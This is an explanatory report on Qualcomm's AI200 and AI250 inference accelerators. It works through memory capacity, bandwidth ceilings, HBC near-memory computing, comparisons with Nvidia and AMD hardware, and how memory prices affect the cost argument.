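# Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 data-center accelerators

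## What Qualcomm announced, and how AI chips answer a query

The AI200 and AI250 are AI accelerators, chips that carry out the heavy arithmetic of AI models. Both are for data centers and are meant for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Qualcomm, a San Diego company best known for its mobile phone processors, announced them together on 27 October 2025. It promised the AI200 for 2026, the AI250 for 2027 and new products every year.

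Qualcomm announced the AI200 and AI250 on Monday, 27 October 2025, although some copies of the press release are dated 28 October. The text from Qualcomm (2025) has a San Diego dateline of the 27th, and Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Soars After Taking Aim at Nvidia With New AI Chips* (2025) reported the news that day.

Customers can buy the AI200 as a bare chip, as a card for a machine they already own, or as part of a full rack, according to Bloomberg's *Qualcomm debuts chip to rival Nvidia in AI accelerator market*. A rack here is a cabinet of linked servers with its own power, cooling and network, and "rack-scale" means the maker designs and sells the cabinet as one product. A bare Qualcomm chip could go into equipment built on a rival's processors, while the full rack competes directly with Nvidia.

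ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Announces New Integrated AI Racks with 768GB Cards* (2025) pointed out that the new designs follow a line of inference cards, the Cloud AI 100, that had been around for years. Bloomberg was therefore only partly right to treat the announcement as Qualcomm's entry into the market. One of the earlier cards, the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, has 128 GB of memory, according to Qualcomm's *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale*. The AI200 card has 768 GB, six times as much. In June 2026 Qualcomm (2026) put the products under a new brand, Dragonfly, and added a third generation, the AI300.

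### One query, from prompt to answer

Most of Qualcomm's claims about these products concern memory. To see why, suppose someone pastes in a document of 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and asks for a summary. The model that answers is stored as a very long list of learned numbers called weights. In this example, it has 70 billion weights of one byte each, which take up 70 GB.

The machine first has to read the prompt. This phase is called prefill, and all 2,000 tokens go through the model together. Each weight that the chip fetches from memory therefore does 2,000 tokens' worth of work, at one multiplication and one addition per token. The whole pass takes roughly 280 trillion operations for 70 GB of reading, or 4,000 operations per byte. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as parallel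 by nature and often limited by computing speed. (Both work at Google, which makes accelerators of its own.)

In the next phase, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all 70 GB of weights again but performs only 140 billion operations. That is two operations per byte instead of 4,000, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data. Writing a 500-token summary means reading the same 70 GB 500 times, or 35 TB in all. Faster memory would therefore speed up decode, while more arithmetic units would barely help.

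Two accelerator companies, Cerebras and Groq, designed chips to keep the weights on the processor itself, in small, fast memory called SRAM. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon became too large for this memory, and that both companies had to add external memory.

The weights are only part of what the machine has to store. As the model processes each token, every one of its layers produces two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", which later tokens will need to consult. Computing them afresh for each new token would be wasteful, so the machine keeps them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, prompt and answer together. If our model has 80 layers, and each key and each value consists of 8 blocks of 128 numbers at two bytes per number, then one token adds

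2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about a third of a megabyte. The 2,000-token document needs about 0.66 GB. A conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 33 GB, nearly half as much as the model itself, and every user has a separate cache.

So the machine must *store* all the weights plus the KV cache of every open conversation. To generate each new token, it must *read* the weights used in the calculation plus that conversation's cache. Operators can reduce the amount of reading per token, which significantly affects any estimate of speed.

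Batching lets the chip advance many conversations by one token in the same pass. With 50 users at 2,000 tokens each, the chip reads the 70 GB of weights once, plus 33 GB of caches, and produces 50 tokens. That is about 2 GB per token, compared with more than 70 GB for a single user. But users share only the weights, so batching doesn't reduce cache reads. If those 50 conversations grow to 100,000 tokens each, the chip must read 1.6 TB of caches per pass, far more than the weights.

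Many recent models also use mixture of experts, which splits much of the network into sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 256 experts. All of them have to sit in memory because the next token might need any one, but the chip reads only a small share of them for each token. These models therefore need memory capacity above all, which is the resource the AI200 offers most of.

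Operators can also run prefill and decode on different servers, so that each phase has hardware that suits it. Qualcomm promises this "disaggregated" inference for the AI250 in its release.

### Capacity, bandwidth and two kinds of memory

Memory capacity is the number of bytes a card or rack can hold. It settles whether a model fits. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can read, and it puts a ceiling on decode:

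passes per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per pass

With 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, our 70 GB model could produce at most 20 tokens per second for a single user, and somewhat fewer in practice. Chip makers have found bandwidth harder to improve than arithmetic speed. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

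Most leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers stack up to 16 memory dies on top of each other and place the stacks right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between them. Qualcomm chose LPDDR for the AI200, the low-power memory found in phones. Ma and Patterson give ballpark figures for one unit of each:

| | One HBM4 stack | One LPDDR5 module |
|---|---|---|
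| Capacity | 48 GB | 16 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 51 GB/s |
| Power | 40 W | 3 W |
| Bandwidth per watt | 41 GB/s | 17 GB/s |
| Capacity per watt | about 1 GB | about 5 GB |

A processor could read the entire contents of the HBM stack 34 times per second, and those of the LPDDR module about three times. The "low-power" in LPDDR's name is accurate only for storage. Per watt, LPDDR holds around five times as many bytes as HBM but moves less than half as many.

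Reaching the 768 GB of an AI200 card would take 16 of those HBM stacks, twice as many as each processor has in Nvidia's Rubin generation. They would draw 640 W and supply 26 TB/s. The same capacity would take 48 of the LPDDR modules, which would draw 144 W and supply 2.4 TB/s. By choosing LPDDR, Qualcomm accepted less bandwidth in exchange for lower power. These figures are for generic parts and can't be used to predict the AI200's own bandwidth, because the card uses a faster version, LPDDR5X.

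Qualcomm's other argument for LPDDR is price, because HBM depends on expensive packaging and, Qualcomm argues, costs more per gigabyte. Some independent evidence supports this indirectly. Ma and Patterson found that a gigabyte of HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while a gigabyte of DDR4, the ordinary kind of server memory, fell to 0.54 of its 2022 price by 2025. DDR4 is related to LPDDR but is a different product. Ma and Patterson expect the divergence to hold in the long run, but all memory prices surged in 2026.

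Large memory capacity also lets a model run on fewer cards, which reduces communication delays. When a model does not fit on one card, the operator must split it across several, and those cards exchange a stream of small messages during decode. Because the messages are small, the delay on each one matters more than the links' bandwidth.

LPDDR has lower bandwidth than HBM, which Qualcomm tries to make up for in the AI250 by doing part of the arithmetic next to the memory. SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm debuts AI200, AI250 data center AI chips* (2025) guessed that Qualcomm might switch to HBM for the second chip, but the company did not.

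### The hardware, then and now

Both accelerators use Qualcomm's Hexagon neural processing unit (NPU), which began in phones, where it ran AI features without draining the battery. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm unveils AI200 and AI250 AI inference accelerators* lists the number formats that recent Hexagon units support, from 2-bit integers to 16-bit floating point. Storing weights in four bits instead of eight halves both the space they occupy and the bytes the chip must read per token during inference, but it may make the answers worse. The list describes the Hexagon family in general, however, and Qualcomm had not said how it would scale the design up.

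The cards within a rack communicate over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards in ordinary computers, so that several cards can work closely on one model ("scale-up"). Ethernet connects the racks to each other ("scale-out"). ServeTheHome considered Ethernet the clear winner for connecting racks but reserved judgment on PCIe until Qualcomm gave details. The racks also support confidential computing, which divides a chip's memory into encrypted sections that only the application using them can read. This would matter to a hospital or bank using rented machines.

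The announced design drew 160 kW per rack, so it needed direct liquid cooling, which pipes coolant to the chips. Tom's Hardware called that much power unprecedented for an inference system, while ServeTheHome put it in the same range as Nvidia's NVL72 rack.

Qualcomm has since revised the rack. The right-hand column below comes from Qualcomm's current product pages, *AI200* and *AI250*, which list the same values for every row. All the figures are Qualcomm's own specifications, not independent measurements.

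| | Announced, October 2025 | Current specification |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per card | 768 GB (AI200) | 768 GB |
| Cards per rack | not given | 56 |
| Memory per rack | not given | 43 TB |
| Rack power | 160 kW | 140 kW |
| Cooling | direct liquid | direct liquid, air |
| Links within the rack | PCIe | PCIe 6.0 |
| Links between racks | Ethernet | Ethernet with RoCE |

RoCE is a protocol that lets one machine read another's memory over Ethernet without involving the other's main processor.

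The memory figures are consistent, since 56 cards of 768 GB make 43,008 GB, or about 43 TB. Qualcomm had already given the 43 TB total in *Building AI inference that scales* (2026), when it showed an AI200 rack at the MWC trade fair in Barcelona. Its overview page still lists 38.6 TB for both racks, but no whole number of 768 GB cards adds up to that, so 43 TB is the safer figure. Qualcomm also lists "over 6 TB" of memory per AI250 server. Eight cards would come to 6.1 TB, and this arithmetic suggests that a rack holds seven servers.

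In October 2025 Qualcomm gave the rack's "power consumption" as 160 kW. The 140 kW figure is a "thermal design power", the heat that the cooling must be able to remove. Qualcomm has not explained the change, and the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing. Dividing 140 kW by 56 cards gives 2.5 kW per card, but the total includes whatever else is in the cabinet, such as network switches and storage, so 2.5 kW is an upper bound on the average per card, not a card's rating. The specification lists the same card count and power figure for air and liquid cooling. As late as 17 November 2026, in a joint release with the cloud provider Cirrascale, Qualcomm described the AI200 rack as liquid-cooled and did not mention air cooling.

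### What the release left out

Qualcomm means the accelerators to compete on speed and cost, but its October announcement gave few details about either. SiliconANGLE noted that Qualcomm disclosed neither the accelerators' processing speed nor their power use. Tom's Hardware could not find out which general-purpose processor would run the servers. Qualcomm also declined to give prices for chips, cards or racks, or the number of NPUs in a rack, according to Arbiterz's *Qualcomm Unveils New AI Chips to Challenge Nvidia and AMD*. Its headline claim for the AI250 was more than ten times the "effective" memory bandwidth of the AI200, but it did not give the AI200's figure.

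The current product pages fill some of these gaps, including bandwidth, but still list no operations per second and no price. Decode speed depends mostly on memory, so outsiders can calculate a ceiling for it from the published specifications. They cannot do the same for prefill, because it depends on arithmetic speed. Without a purchase price, they also cannot check the promise of a low total cost of ownership (the purchase price plus power, cooling and operation over the hardware's life).

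Anyone judging the announcement is left asking whether a given model fits on a card or a rack along with its users' KV caches, and how many tokens per second the AI200's bandwidth could then support. For the AI250, they also need to know whether "effective" bandwidth means bandwidth that a real model could use during decode or a larger number that applies only inside the memory stack. The remaining question is whether Qualcomm shipped the hardware on schedule to paying customers.

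## Will a model fit on the AI200, and how fast could it run?

The published specifications are enough to check whether a model and its users' KV caches fit in the card's 768 GB. They also give an upper limit on decode speed, which is memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per pass. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the same limit for eight other devices.

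Qualcomm gives the AI200's bandwidth only for a whole rack of 56 cards. The total is 414 TB/s, or about 7.4 TB/s per card. Qualcomm's AI250 page implies the same figure, since it lists 133 TB/s of "effective" bandwidth per card and describes that as 18 times the AI200's. At 7.4 TB/s, an AI200 card could read its entire memory about 9.6 times a second.

That is a lot of bandwidth for LPDDR. The generic modules in Ma and Patterson's figures would supply only 2.4 TB/s at this capacity. According to the survey, a flagship phone gets about 77 GB/s from its LPDDR5X, so one AI200 card has about 96 times the memory bandwidth of a phone. Presumably Qualcomm runs a large number of memory channels in parallel. The AI200's bandwidth is close to that of the HBM accelerators that were current when Qualcomm announced it. The survey lists 7.37 TB/s for Google's TPU v7 and 8.0 TB/s for Nvidia's B200.

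### Three cases on one card

All the speeds below are ceilings, not predictions.

| | Memory needed | Read per pass | Passes per second | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 405 billion parameters, 8 bits, one user | 405 GB | 405 GB | 18 | 18 |
| Same model, 32 users with 10 GB of cache each | 725 GB | 725 GB | 10 | 326 |
| Mixture of experts, 1 trillion parameters (32 billion active), 4 bits, one user | 500 GB | 16 GB | 460 | 460 |

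"Dense" means the model uses all its weights for every token. The one-user rows leave out the user's own cache; including it would lower the ceiling somewhat.

Going from one user to 32 multiplies the dense model's total output by 18 but cuts each user's speed from 18 tokens per second to 10. Ten tokens per second is a little faster than most people read, which is fine for a chatbot. At that speed, a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens before it answers would keep its user waiting for about eight minutes. A 10 GB cache holds a conversation of about 19,000 tokens, if the model has the 126 layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and two-byte cache entries.

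The 32-user case only just fits. Qualcomm's overview page gives a lower figure of 38.6 TB per rack, which implies 689 GB per card. If only that much memory is available to models, the card would have room for 28 such users.

The mixture-of-experts model looks far better, because a single token needs only 16 GB of its weights. Batching erodes this advantage, since different users' tokens go to different experts. Suppose the model has 384 experts per layer and sends each token to 8 of them, as Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model of this size, does. If 32 tokens choose their experts evenly and independently, the share of experts in use is

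1 − (1 − 8/384)³² ≈ 49%.

Each pass then reads about 250 GB instead of 16 GB. The maximum drops from 460 passes per second to 30, so 32 users together get about 950 tokens per second, only twice what one user had alone. Reading their caches would reduce that further. Much larger batches raise throughput again, because once nearly every expert is in use, additional users share weights the card is already reading. With 256 users, the total could reach about 3,800 tokens per second before cache reads, but the card would have only 1 GB left for each user's cache. The single-user figure of 460 is therefore a poor estimate of a busy service's speed.

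### Comparison with Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia and AMD publish the same quantities for their current accelerators, the Rubin and the MI455X. Both are GPUs, chips descended from graphics processors, and use HBM4. All figures are the makers' specifications. The last column is bandwidth divided by capacity.

| | Capacity | Bandwidth | Full reads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI200 card | 768 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 9.6 |
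| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 67 |
| AMD MI455X GPU | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 54 |
| AI200 rack (56 cards) | 43 TB | 414 TB/s | 9.6 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 rack (72 GPUs) | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 68 |
| AMD Helios rack (72 GPUs) | 31 TB | 1,670 TB/s | 54 |

Older articles list a higher bandwidth for the Rubin. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists 22 TB/s. AMD's rack is twice as wide as Qualcomm's.

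The 32-user case needs 725 GB, which would fit on one AI200 card, two AMD MI455X GPUs or three Nvidia Rubin GPUs. Assuming the work divides perfectly, each user would get at most 10 tokens per second on the AI200, compared with 64 on the AMD GPUs and 79 on the Nvidia GPUs, which is roughly six to eight times as fast.

Qualcomm calls its 43 TB per rack "industry-leading", which is true of memory attached directly to the accelerators. But an NVL72 rack can also hold up to 54 TB of LPDDR5X attached to its CPUs. The GPUs reach this memory over links with a combined bandwidth of 65 TB/s, so reading all of it would take about a second. That is too slow for weights used in every pass, but fast enough for storing the caches of inactive users. An Nvidia rack can therefore also use cheaper memory for some of the work that would make a buyer want the AI200's extra capacity.

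The AI200 suits jobs that keep a lot in memory but read little of it at a time, such as hosting dozens of models that are mostly idle, or serving a very large mixture-of-experts model to a few simultaneous users. It also works for overnight document processing, because nobody is waiting for each token. Accelerators with HBM are better for dense models, for reasoning models and agents that write long outputs while someone waits, and for many simultaneous long conversations.

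NAND Research's *Qualcomm Introduces AI200 & AI250 for Data Center Inference* also names multi-model serving and long contexts as good uses for the card. But it suggests that capacity matters more than bandwidth when language models generate text, and that the lower bandwidth would mainly hurt image and multimodal work. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above, unless the model is sparse or there are few users.

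### Can it run a 10-trillion-parameter model?

Qualcomm says the AI200 supports models of up to 10 trillion parameters, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. It does not say at what precision, on how many cards or at what speed. The table fills in these values for a dense model, using the smallest number of cards that can hold the weights.

| Precision | Weights | Cards needed | Ceiling on those cards | Ceiling on a full rack |
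|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 20 TB | 27 | 10 tokens/s | 21 tokens/s |
| 8 bits | 10 TB | 14 | 10 tokens/s | 41 tokens/s |
| 4 bits | 5 TB | 7 | 10 tokens/s | 83 tokens/s |

The model fits in a rack at any of these precisions. On the minimum number of cards, its maximum speed is always about 10 tokens per second, because the weights nearly fill the memory and the cards can read their full memory only 9.6 times a second.

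Qualcomm claims that a single AI250 server can support a model of more than 10 trillion parameters. If a server holds eight cards, it has less than 5 bits of memory per parameter, so the weights would have to be stored at about 4 bits each. Eight AI200 cards have the same capacity. On either server, 10 trillion 4-bit weights would take up 5 TB and leave 1.1 TB for cache. That is enough for about 27 users with full 128,000-token contexts, if each token took up as much cache as in the 70-billion-parameter example (a third of a megabyte).

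A model this large would almost certainly be a mixture of experts. If 3.2% of its parameters were active, as in the trillion-parameter case, eight cards could in theory give one user 370 tokens per second. The claim is credible in terms of capacity, even for one server at 4 bits. Whether the speed would be acceptable depends on how sparse the model is and how many people use it. Qualcomm lists contexts of up to a million tokens for the AI250 and 128,000 for the AI200. Both cards hold 768 GB, so something other than capacity must limit the AI200's context, most likely bandwidth.

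### How the estimate can mislead

The calculation leaves out prefill. Reading a 100,000-token prompt with the 405-billion-parameter model takes at least 81 quadrillion operations. The two Rubin GPUs needed to hold that model could finish in 2.3 seconds at their listed 8-bit peak. Qualcomm lists no such peak for the AI200, but if a card performed one quadrillion operations per second (an arbitrary number), the user would wait 81 seconds for the first token of the answer. Prefill speed could matter more than decode speed for coding agents, which often read far more than they write.

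Splitting a model across cards adds communication time, which the ceiling also leaves out. If eight AI200 cards share the 405-billion-parameter model so that each holds a slice of every layer, their combined bandwidth allows one pass every 6.8 milliseconds, or 146 tokens per second. But the cards have to exchange results about twice per layer, or 252 times per token. If each exchange took 10 microseconds, which is a guess because Qualcomm has published no figure, the exchanges would add 2.5 milliseconds per token and lower the ceiling to 107 tokens per second.

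Prefill sends far more data over the same links. For the 100,000-token prompt, each card would have to send at least 800 GB. A full-width PCIe 6.0 connection carries about 128 GB/s in each direction, so sending it would take more than six seconds. Nvidia lists 3 TB/s per GPU for NVLink, its own connection between GPUs. If that figure counts both directions, as is usual, the same transfer would take about half a second.

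Software usually lowers real speeds too. The survey attributes the gap between measured rates and ceilings to cache reads, attention calculations and scheduling. Speculative decoding can raise speeds instead. A small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass, so a user can receive more than one token per pass.

### Measurements of the older chip

No independent benchmark of the AI200 was public as of early December 2026. Qualcomm and Cirrascale opened the hardware to selected customers for evaluation and benchmarking on 17 November, but their announcement included no performance results.

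The best available substitute for a test of the AI200 is a test of the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, which has 548 GB/s of bandwidth per card, about a fourteenth of the AI200's. In *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters*, Sada, Tatineni and colleagues (2025) compared the card with Nvidia and AMD GPUs on 15 open models of 117 million to 90 billion parameters. They ran the models in vLLM, a widely used serving program, sent a fixed prompt in 32 to 256 simultaneous requests, and measured power with each vendor's tool. Qualcomm provided hardware access and technical help.

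By their figures, the Qualcomm chip produced more tokens per joule than the fastest GPU setup on 12 of the 15 models. With Llama 3.1 8B, half a Qualcomm card generated 5,531 tokens per second at 148 watts, against 4,338 at 260 watts for an Nvidia A100. With Llama 3.3 70B, a single Nvidia H200 produced about 29% more tokens per joule than the Qualcomm setup. The H200 generated 5,366 tokens per second at 317 watts, against 5,793 at 441 watts for one and a half Qualcomm cards.

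These numbers need caution because some conflict with the chip's specification. Sada and colleagues report 4,528 tokens per second for the 70-billion-parameter Llama on one Qualcomm card. Even at 4 bits, the weights take up 35 GB, so the card's memory bandwidth of 548 GB/s allows at most 16 passes through them per second. With all 256 requests in one batch, that limits the card to about 4,000 tokens per second, which is below the reported rate even before counting cache reads.

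Model size also has surprisingly little effect in the paper's results. On one card, a 20-billion-parameter model ran slightly faster than GPT-2, which is 170 times smaller. This suggests that something other than the accelerators, perhaps request handling, affected many of the results. The paper does not state the precision of each model, and it warns that vLLM had compatibility problems on the machine with Nvidia's newest chip. The results are reasonable evidence that the older card draws little power with small models, but not of how close the AI200 will get to its ceiling.

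The paper is more useful on software. To run a model on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, engineers had to convert it into Qualcomm's own format, which could take hours. They could then reuse the converted model on other compatible cards. Qualcomm's tools automated most of the steps. An AI200 buyer should ask how long it takes to get a newly released model running.

MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark, is even less useful here. Qualcomm's *Cloud AI 100 MLPerf 2.1 Inference performance* (2022) lists an object-detection result of 1,436 images per second at 568 watts for a server with eight of the original Cloud AI 100 cards. Object detection involves no token-by-token decode, so this result can't be used to estimate how fast a language model would run.

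### What the memory shortage does to the cost argument

Qualcomm chose LPDDR partly because it was cheap. In spring 2026 Wccftech reported contract prices of around $10 per gigabyte for LPDDR5, three times the early 2025 level, and long-term agreements at up to $21. It also cited a forecast from the market research firm TrendForce that prices for mobile DRAM, which includes LPDDR, would nearly double in the second quarter. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* projected a further rise of 8–13% in the third quarter. Applying both forecasts to the $10 price gives $21 to $22, so $21 is probably a more realistic figure for late 2026 than $10.

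At $21 per gigabyte, the memory on one AI200 card costs about $16,000, and the memory in a rack about $900,000. At early 2025 prices, the rack's memory would have cost around $140,000. Qualcomm's purchase terms are not public.

HBM has also become more expensive, but on a different schedule. TrendForce puts its average price at $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 and $3.70 in 2027, or about $13 and $30 per gigabyte (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). For HBM4, the type in the Rubin and the MI455X, the 2027 range is $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At the top contract price of $21, a gigabyte of LPDDR cost more in 2026 than an average gigabyte of HBM. LPDDR should again be cheaper in 2027, between an eighth and a half below HBM4, if it stays at $21.

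That would still be a much smaller discount than ordinary memory used to have. HBM3e, the generation before HBM4, once cost four to five times as much as DDR5 server memory, but TrendForce expected the gap to narrow to one to two times by the end of 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*.

Price per gigabyte also flatters LPDDR, since buyers of inference hardware need bandwidth too:

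| | Memory cost per accelerator | Memory cost per TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| AI200, LPDDR at $10 per GB | $7,700 | $1,040 |
| AI200, LPDDR at $21 per GB | $16,100 | $2,180 |
| Rubin, HBM4 at $24 per GB | $6,900 | $360 |
| Rubin, HBM4 at $44 per GB | $12,700 | $660 |

Even in the comparison most favorable to Qualcomm, a unit of bandwidth costs over 50% more with LPDDR. The table covers only memory chips, not processors or HBM's expensive packaging, so it doesn't show which finished product is cheaper. LPDDR prices affect Nvidia too. At $21 per gigabyte, the 54 TB of LPDDR that an NVL72 rack can hold would cost $1.1 million.

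For decode work limited by bandwidth, an AI200 card matches or beats a Rubin GPU on purchase cost for the same work only if its price is at most about 39% of the Rubin's. For work limited by memory capacity, the AI200 could cost up to 2.7 times as much as the Rubin and still break even.

Memory prices are unlikely to fall soon. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts of smaller increases for general-purpose DRAM through 2027, but no decline. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) projects that memory of all kinds, including flash storage, will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. High memory prices make it harder to sell an accelerator whose main attraction is a large amount of memory.

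Qualcomm also has to secure the memory chips. Han reported in October that memory makers have committed up to 70% of their capacity to long-term deals (*Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, 2026). AI companies and cloud providers are signing these deals for three to five years. Unless Qualcomm has one too, it will have to compete for the remaining capacity just as it tries to increase production.

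## How to read the AI250's bandwidth claim

In October 2025 Qualcomm promised that the AI250 would deliver "greater than 10x higher effective memory bandwidth" through near-memory computing, which does part of the arithmetic next to the memory. It did not describe the design. At its investor day on 24 June 2026, Qualcomm named the design High Bandwidth Compute (HBC) and raised the figure to 133 TB/s per card, 18 times the AI200's 7.4 TB/s. Qualcomm wrote that the AI250 "is designed to enable" this bandwidth, so the figure is a target, not a measurement.

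If a model could use all of the claimed bandwidth, one AI250 card could read its entire 768 GB of memory 173 times a second. In the earlier case of 32 users sharing a 405-billion-parameter model, each user could get up to 183 tokens per second from one AI250 card, compared with 10 from an AI200 card and 79 from three Rubin GPUs. Whether real models could come close depends on how HBC works and on what Qualcomm means by "effective".

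### How HBC works

The blocks of cells inside a memory chip work in parallel, and together they can supply data much faster than the chip's external connections can carry it. HBC puts arithmetic units where they can use that internal speed. Each HBC stack has several LPDDR dies on top of a compute die, linked by through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical connections running through the dies. The data travel micrometers instead of millimeters, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Qualcomm's HBC Silicon Passes the Lab. Volume Is the Real Test* (2026).

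Peddie explains in *Qualcomm pushes compute next to memory* that the stacks sit on an ordinary organic substrate, which is cheaper and easier to obtain than the packaging HBM needs. TrendForce's *Qualcomm Reportedly Enlists Samsung, SK hynix as HBC Memory Partners* (2026), citing the news outlet The Elec, reports that Qualcomm designs the compute die and the vias, Samsung and SK hynix stack the memory, and TSMC supports the packaging.

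HBC reduces the data moved to and from the main processor during decode. Suppose one step of a model multiplies the current token's 8,192 numbers by a table of 8,192 × 8,192 one-byte weights. An accelerator with HBM fetches the whole 67 MB table and does the multiplication in the processor. With HBC, the main processor sends the 8,192 numbers to the stack that holds the table. The compute die reads the weights from the memory above it, does the multiplication and sends back 8,192 results. At two bytes per number, the link to the main processor carries 33 KB instead of 67 MB, about 2,000 times less.

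The saving is even larger for attention, the step that reads the KV cache for each token. In the 70-billion-parameter example, one layer's cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes 410 MB. If the model has 64 attention heads, the data going in and out for one token totals about 33 KB, or roughly 1/12,500 of the cache's size.

Batching shrinks the saving on weights. With 256 users in a batch, an HBM accelerator still reads the 67 MB of weights only once, while HBC has to move 256 sets of inputs and results, about 8 MB, so the saving falls from 2,000-fold to 8-fold. The saving on attention stays the same because users don't share caches.

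### HBM, custom HBM and SRAM

Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators connect the HBM stacks to the processor through a silicon interposer, a slice of silicon with tens of thousands of fine wires. Every weight crosses those wires each time the processor uses it. HBM is therefore about as fast across its interface as it is inside the stack, according to the first part of Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM*. HBC's internal speed is several times its external speed.

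Memory makers now also let customers tailor the logic die at the bottom of an HBM stack, and Qualcomm expects people to ask whether HBC is just a version of this. Qualcomm replies that a custom base die improves how data leave the stack, for example through better buffering, but the processor still does the multiplication. The distinction is fair for the products Qualcomm describes. If a memory maker put arithmetic units into the base die, the distinction would be much weaker, and HBC's main remaining advantages would be cheaper memory and packaging.

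The third alternative is to hold the whole model in SRAM on the processor. Tony Pialis, who runs Qualcomm's data-center business, told investors that HBC offers "all of the performance advantage of SRAM" with the capacity of HBM, according to Qualcomm's investor-day transcript (2026). A month later, in the second part of Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM* (2026), Rashid Attar, a senior vice president of engineering, was more careful. He concedes that for feed-forward layers (the layers that apply fixed weights), when batches are small and users need fast responses, SRAM usually costs least per unit of throughput, and it equals or beats HBC on energy per token.

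Attar counters that attention takes up a growing share of the work as conversations get longer, and that SRAM handles attention badly because the cache keeps growing. The arithmetic supports this for busy services. In the earlier example of 50 users, caches go from 32% to 96% of the bytes read per pass as conversations grow from 2,000 to 100,000 tokens. But Qualcomm itself expects SRAM to do as well or better for a buyer who serves short requests from a few impatient users.

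### What "effective" means

In Qualcomm's *The next frontier in AI inference infrastructure*, Attar defines effective bandwidth as the bandwidth inside the memory, rather than that of the external interface. The 133 TB/s is thus the combined rate at which all the compute dies on a card could read the memory stacked on them. The 19.2 TB/s that Nvidia lists for a Rubin GPU is the rate at which the GPU itself can receive data. Qualcomm's figure is 6.9 times Nvidia's, but that advantage would apply only to operations that the compute dies perform. For everything else, data must travel over the link to the main processor, and Qualcomm has not published that link's speed.

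The total also assumes that every stack is in use at once, because each compute die has fast access only to the memory above it. If a mixture-of-experts model stored each expert whole in one stack, a token would use the bandwidth of only the stacks holding the experts it needed. Software could instead split every expert across all the stacks, but the stacks would then have to exchange more data.

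Another condition is that the model sits entirely in HBC memory. Qualcomm lists "over 6 TB" of "HBC memory" per AI250 server. This matches the full memory of eight cards, so each card's memory is probably all in HBC stacks. TechRadar reads the specification the same way. The inference depends on a server having eight cards, though, and Qualcomm has not stated the number or size of the stacks.

The card's speed depends heavily on how much of its 768 GB is HBC. If half were ordinary LPDDR running at the AI200's rate, reading that half would take 52 milliseconds, while a card with only HBC could read all 768 GB in 5.8 milliseconds.

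Some reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm reveals HBC near-memory AI architecture, AI250 and AI350 accelerators*, state that Qualcomm has not disclosed HBC's actual bandwidth. The total per card was already public, but the bandwidth per stack was not. For comparison, Tom's Hardware cites a proposal by the chip-design company GUC to stack up to four DRAM layers on logic, for about 5 TB/s. An AI250 card would need 27 stacks at that speed to reach its total bandwidth. Nexithon Technologies also mentions four layers for HBC. If each layer held 4 GB, which is an assumption, the card's 768 GB would take 48 stacks, and each would need to supply 2.8 TB/s. The speed per stack therefore looks plausible, and fitting so many stacks on a card may be the harder problem.

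### How much faster would decode get?

HBC speeds up only the part of decode that runs in the stacks. If that part takes up a share *f* of decode time on the older machine and becomes 18 times faster, the whole speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/18).

The last column of this table uses 6.9 instead of 18, to compare one AI250 card with one Rubin GPU.

| Share of decode time that speeds up | Gain over AI200 | Gain over Rubin |
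|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| 70% | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 6.7× | 4.3× |
| 99% | 15× | 6.5× |

Even if HBC were infinitely fast, a share of 90% would limit the gain to tenfold.

The example of eight AI200 cards sharing the 405-billion-parameter model gives an idea of *f*. Reading the weights took 6.8 milliseconds per token, and exchanges between the cards took 2.5 (assuming 10 microseconds per exchange), so *f* is 73%. On eight AI250 cards, the reading would take only 0.4 milliseconds, but the exchanges would still take 2.5 because both generations connect their cards by PCIe 6.0. The ceiling would rise from 107 tokens per second to 345, a gain of 3.2 times rather than 18.

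The same model fits on a single AI250 card, where its ceiling is 328 tokens per second with no exchanges between cards. Using the other seven cards would raise one user's rate by only 5%. HBC would make the card's large capacity more valuable, because it favors running a model on as few cards as possible. The dies within a card still have to exchange results, so the real rate would be below 328.

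Prefill would gain little from higher bandwidth because arithmetic speed limits it. If half of a request's time on an AI200 went to prefill, the whole request could become at most 1.9 times faster. Operators can avoid this limit by running prefill on other servers, as Qualcomm intends, but they have to buy those servers too.

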